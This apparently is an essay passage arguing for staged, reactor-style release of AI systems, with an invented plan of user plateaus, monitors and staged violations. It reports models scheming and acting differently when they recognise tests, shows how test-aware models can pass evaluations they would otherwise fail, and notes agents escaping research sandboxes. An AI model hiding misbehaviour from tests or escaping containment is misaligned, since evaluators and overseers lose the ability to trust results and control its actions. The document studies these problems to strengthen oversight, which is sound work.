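Uranium behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, but according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition.

AI models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes training OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Across 26 sets of situations designed to tempt the model, covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent after the training. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated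 that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if the model thought it was in a test and more common if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better recognition of tests, but the study couldn't determine how much.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collects other figures. Apollo Research found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being under evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Anthropic reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

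Li and colleagues therefore measured directly how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether a conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and within each company's models the newest did best. The scores depended partly on which model had written the real conversations, and the researchers had to correct for this bias. They also measured only how well models recognize tests when asked, which differs from whether models think about the question unprompted.

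Suppose a model fails seriously in 10 of every 10,000 real sessions, but recognizes 80 percent of test sessions as tests and always behaves well in those. A test of 10,000 sessions would find about 2 failures. If the limit were 5, the model would pass even though its real failure rate is twice the limit.

Evaluators have at least begun to treat a test as a faulty instrument when the model recognizes it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results unreliable. A reactor crew that didn't trust a detector would likewise decline to rely on it and wait for a working one.

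Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect when it is being tested, is a good reason to use staged release instead of relying on tests alone. A model that correctly distinguishes a small group of real users from a test has no reason to behave as it does in tests. Bostrom's objection still applies, because a model could also behave well until it gets a larger release or more permissions.

### Abilities that arrive between two tests

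Smaller steps help against a fault only if the fault takes more than one step to develop. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an online post, cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in the computing power used for training. A change in risk might therefore take a threefold increase or less. OpenAI's early plan was to test at every doubling, which would put at least one test inside a threefold change. Anthropic planned at the time to test at every fourfold increase, so the whole change could happen between two tests. Neither schedule would detect an ability that appears when someone gives an old model a new tool.

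Recent experience supports OpenAI's continuous view more than Soares's. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated Astra as Critical in September. The models passed through the levels in order, and the company noticed each one. But seven months is a short time to build safeguards, and a steady climb so far doesn't rule out a later jump. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI lengthened one step in August, delaying its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behavior and the safeguards.

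### Retesting a changed model

A plant's staff have to retest a pump after they repair or modify it. AI developers can retest more easily. An automated test suite can run overnight on a new version, and OpenAI checks whether tricks that worked on earlier models also work on new ones. The copies of one model are also identical, so a result from one copy holds for all of them. Regulators had to work much harder to count tests at one AP1000 reactor toward another.

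It is hard to decide what counts as a change to an AI system. Besides releasing a new version, a company can change the system without altering its weights by rewriting its standing instructions, connecting it to customers' files or letting it run for a day instead of an hour. When North Anna's staff reloaded the core, the readings were wrong even though the staff had not altered the detectors. An equivalent rule for AI would require new tests after any change to the model, its tools, its permissions or its monitors.

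### Who may refuse the next step

In the United States, managers decide whether a reactor proceeds past a hold point, but an agency can suspend the licence, whereas only the company decides whether to release an AI system.

A government veto would be harder to design for AI than for reactors. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), release decisions are hard to govern because their later effects are uncertain and there are many ways to release a model. A regulator would need staff who understood systems that change every few months, and a veto could hold back a careful company while a careless one abroad went ahead. The French regulator's consents at Flamanville also had little visible effect.

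The best argument for a veto comes from Chernobyl, where startup crews found the control rod fault in 1983 but nobody with the power to stop the reactor had an incentive to do so. An AI company's safety staff may be in a similar position when a large release is due. Embedded evaluators can't make the company delay a release. In the meantime, a named approver inside the company is worth having if that person isn't responsible for sales and the approval criteria are numerical.

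### An illustrative plan

The company, the system and the figures in this plan are invented. The system is an AI agent that writes and runs software for customers. A "serious failure" is any action that exceeds the agent's written permissions and affects a person or computer system outside the task.

The agent can have one of two sets of permissions. Under set A, it works on a copy of the customer's code for up to an hour with no outside connections. Under set B, it can work for a day and reach a list of approved sites. Each step may increase the number of users or the permissions, but not both, and the count of clean sessions restarts when the permissions increase.

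| Plateau | Users | Permissions | Sessions | Serious failures that the clean record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company staff | A | 10,000 | No record yet |
| 2 | 500 selected customers | A | 30,000 | 9 |
| 3 | The public | A | 120,000 | 9 |
| 4 | Company staff | B | 10,000 | No record yet |
| 5 | 500 selected customers | B | 30,000 | 9 |

The figure of nine comes from giving each larger group three times as many sessions as have been completed so far without a failure. It is based on the assumption that customers behave like staff, so the real bound is higher.

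Before plateau 1, the company runs 3,000 staged violations in a sealed environment, and the monitor must catch every one. That would show a miss rate below 0.1 percent. To leave any plateau, the agent must meet these criteria:

1. It has had no serious failure.
2. The number of flagged sessions is inside the range forecast beforehand. At plateau 3, at the rate of 4 in 10,000 used earlier, that is 34 to 62.
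3. The monitor has caught every staged violation that testers hid among the real sessions.
4. Every earlier test has passed again since the last change to the model, tools, permissions or monitor.

The automatic cut-off stops a session as soon as the monitor detects an action outside the permissions, and a person reviews it afterwards. OpenAI's rule for its internal work is looser. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, the company halts a flagged process if staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and an agent can do a lot in that time. A second limit caps daily sessions at 20 percent above the plan for the plateau, like the reactor trip that crews reset before each power increase. After any serious failure, all users go back to the previous plateau, or lose access if there is none, and the count restarts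 once engineers have explained the failure.

The plan names the head of safety, who approves each increase in writing, and a deputy. An outside evaluator must also sign before plateaus 3 and 4, because those steps bring in the public and the new permissions. The approvers may not change a plateau's criteria while the agent is at that plateau.

A company could adopt most of this today. Session caps, forecasts, staged violations, repeated tests and written approval need no new science. Automatic monitoring already exists, but it takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives OpenAI's figure as roughly 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models. Requiring an outside evaluator's sign-off would take only a contract, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators such a contract.

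It is less certain that the sealed environment would stay sealed. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents found ways out of its research environments when the company asked them to try. The 3,000 staged violations are also weaker evidence than they look, because a model that detects they are staged may behave differently when it commits a real violation.

AI developers can't yet copy some parts of the reactor method. Nobody can calculate the failure rate at plateau 3 from a theory of how the agent works, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. When a single failure could kill thousands of people, nine would be as unacceptable as ninety, and no affordable number of sessions would bring the upper bound on the failure rate low enough. Developers need a different kind of evidence for such failures, such as tests showing that the system lacks the necessary ability, or permissions that prevent it from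 using that ability. Once a model has the ability and wide access, the plan above can't show that it is safe.

The company would also have to decide for itself that up to nine serious failures under permission set A were acceptable. Starr would have left that decision to the public, and no American regulator has the job of making it.
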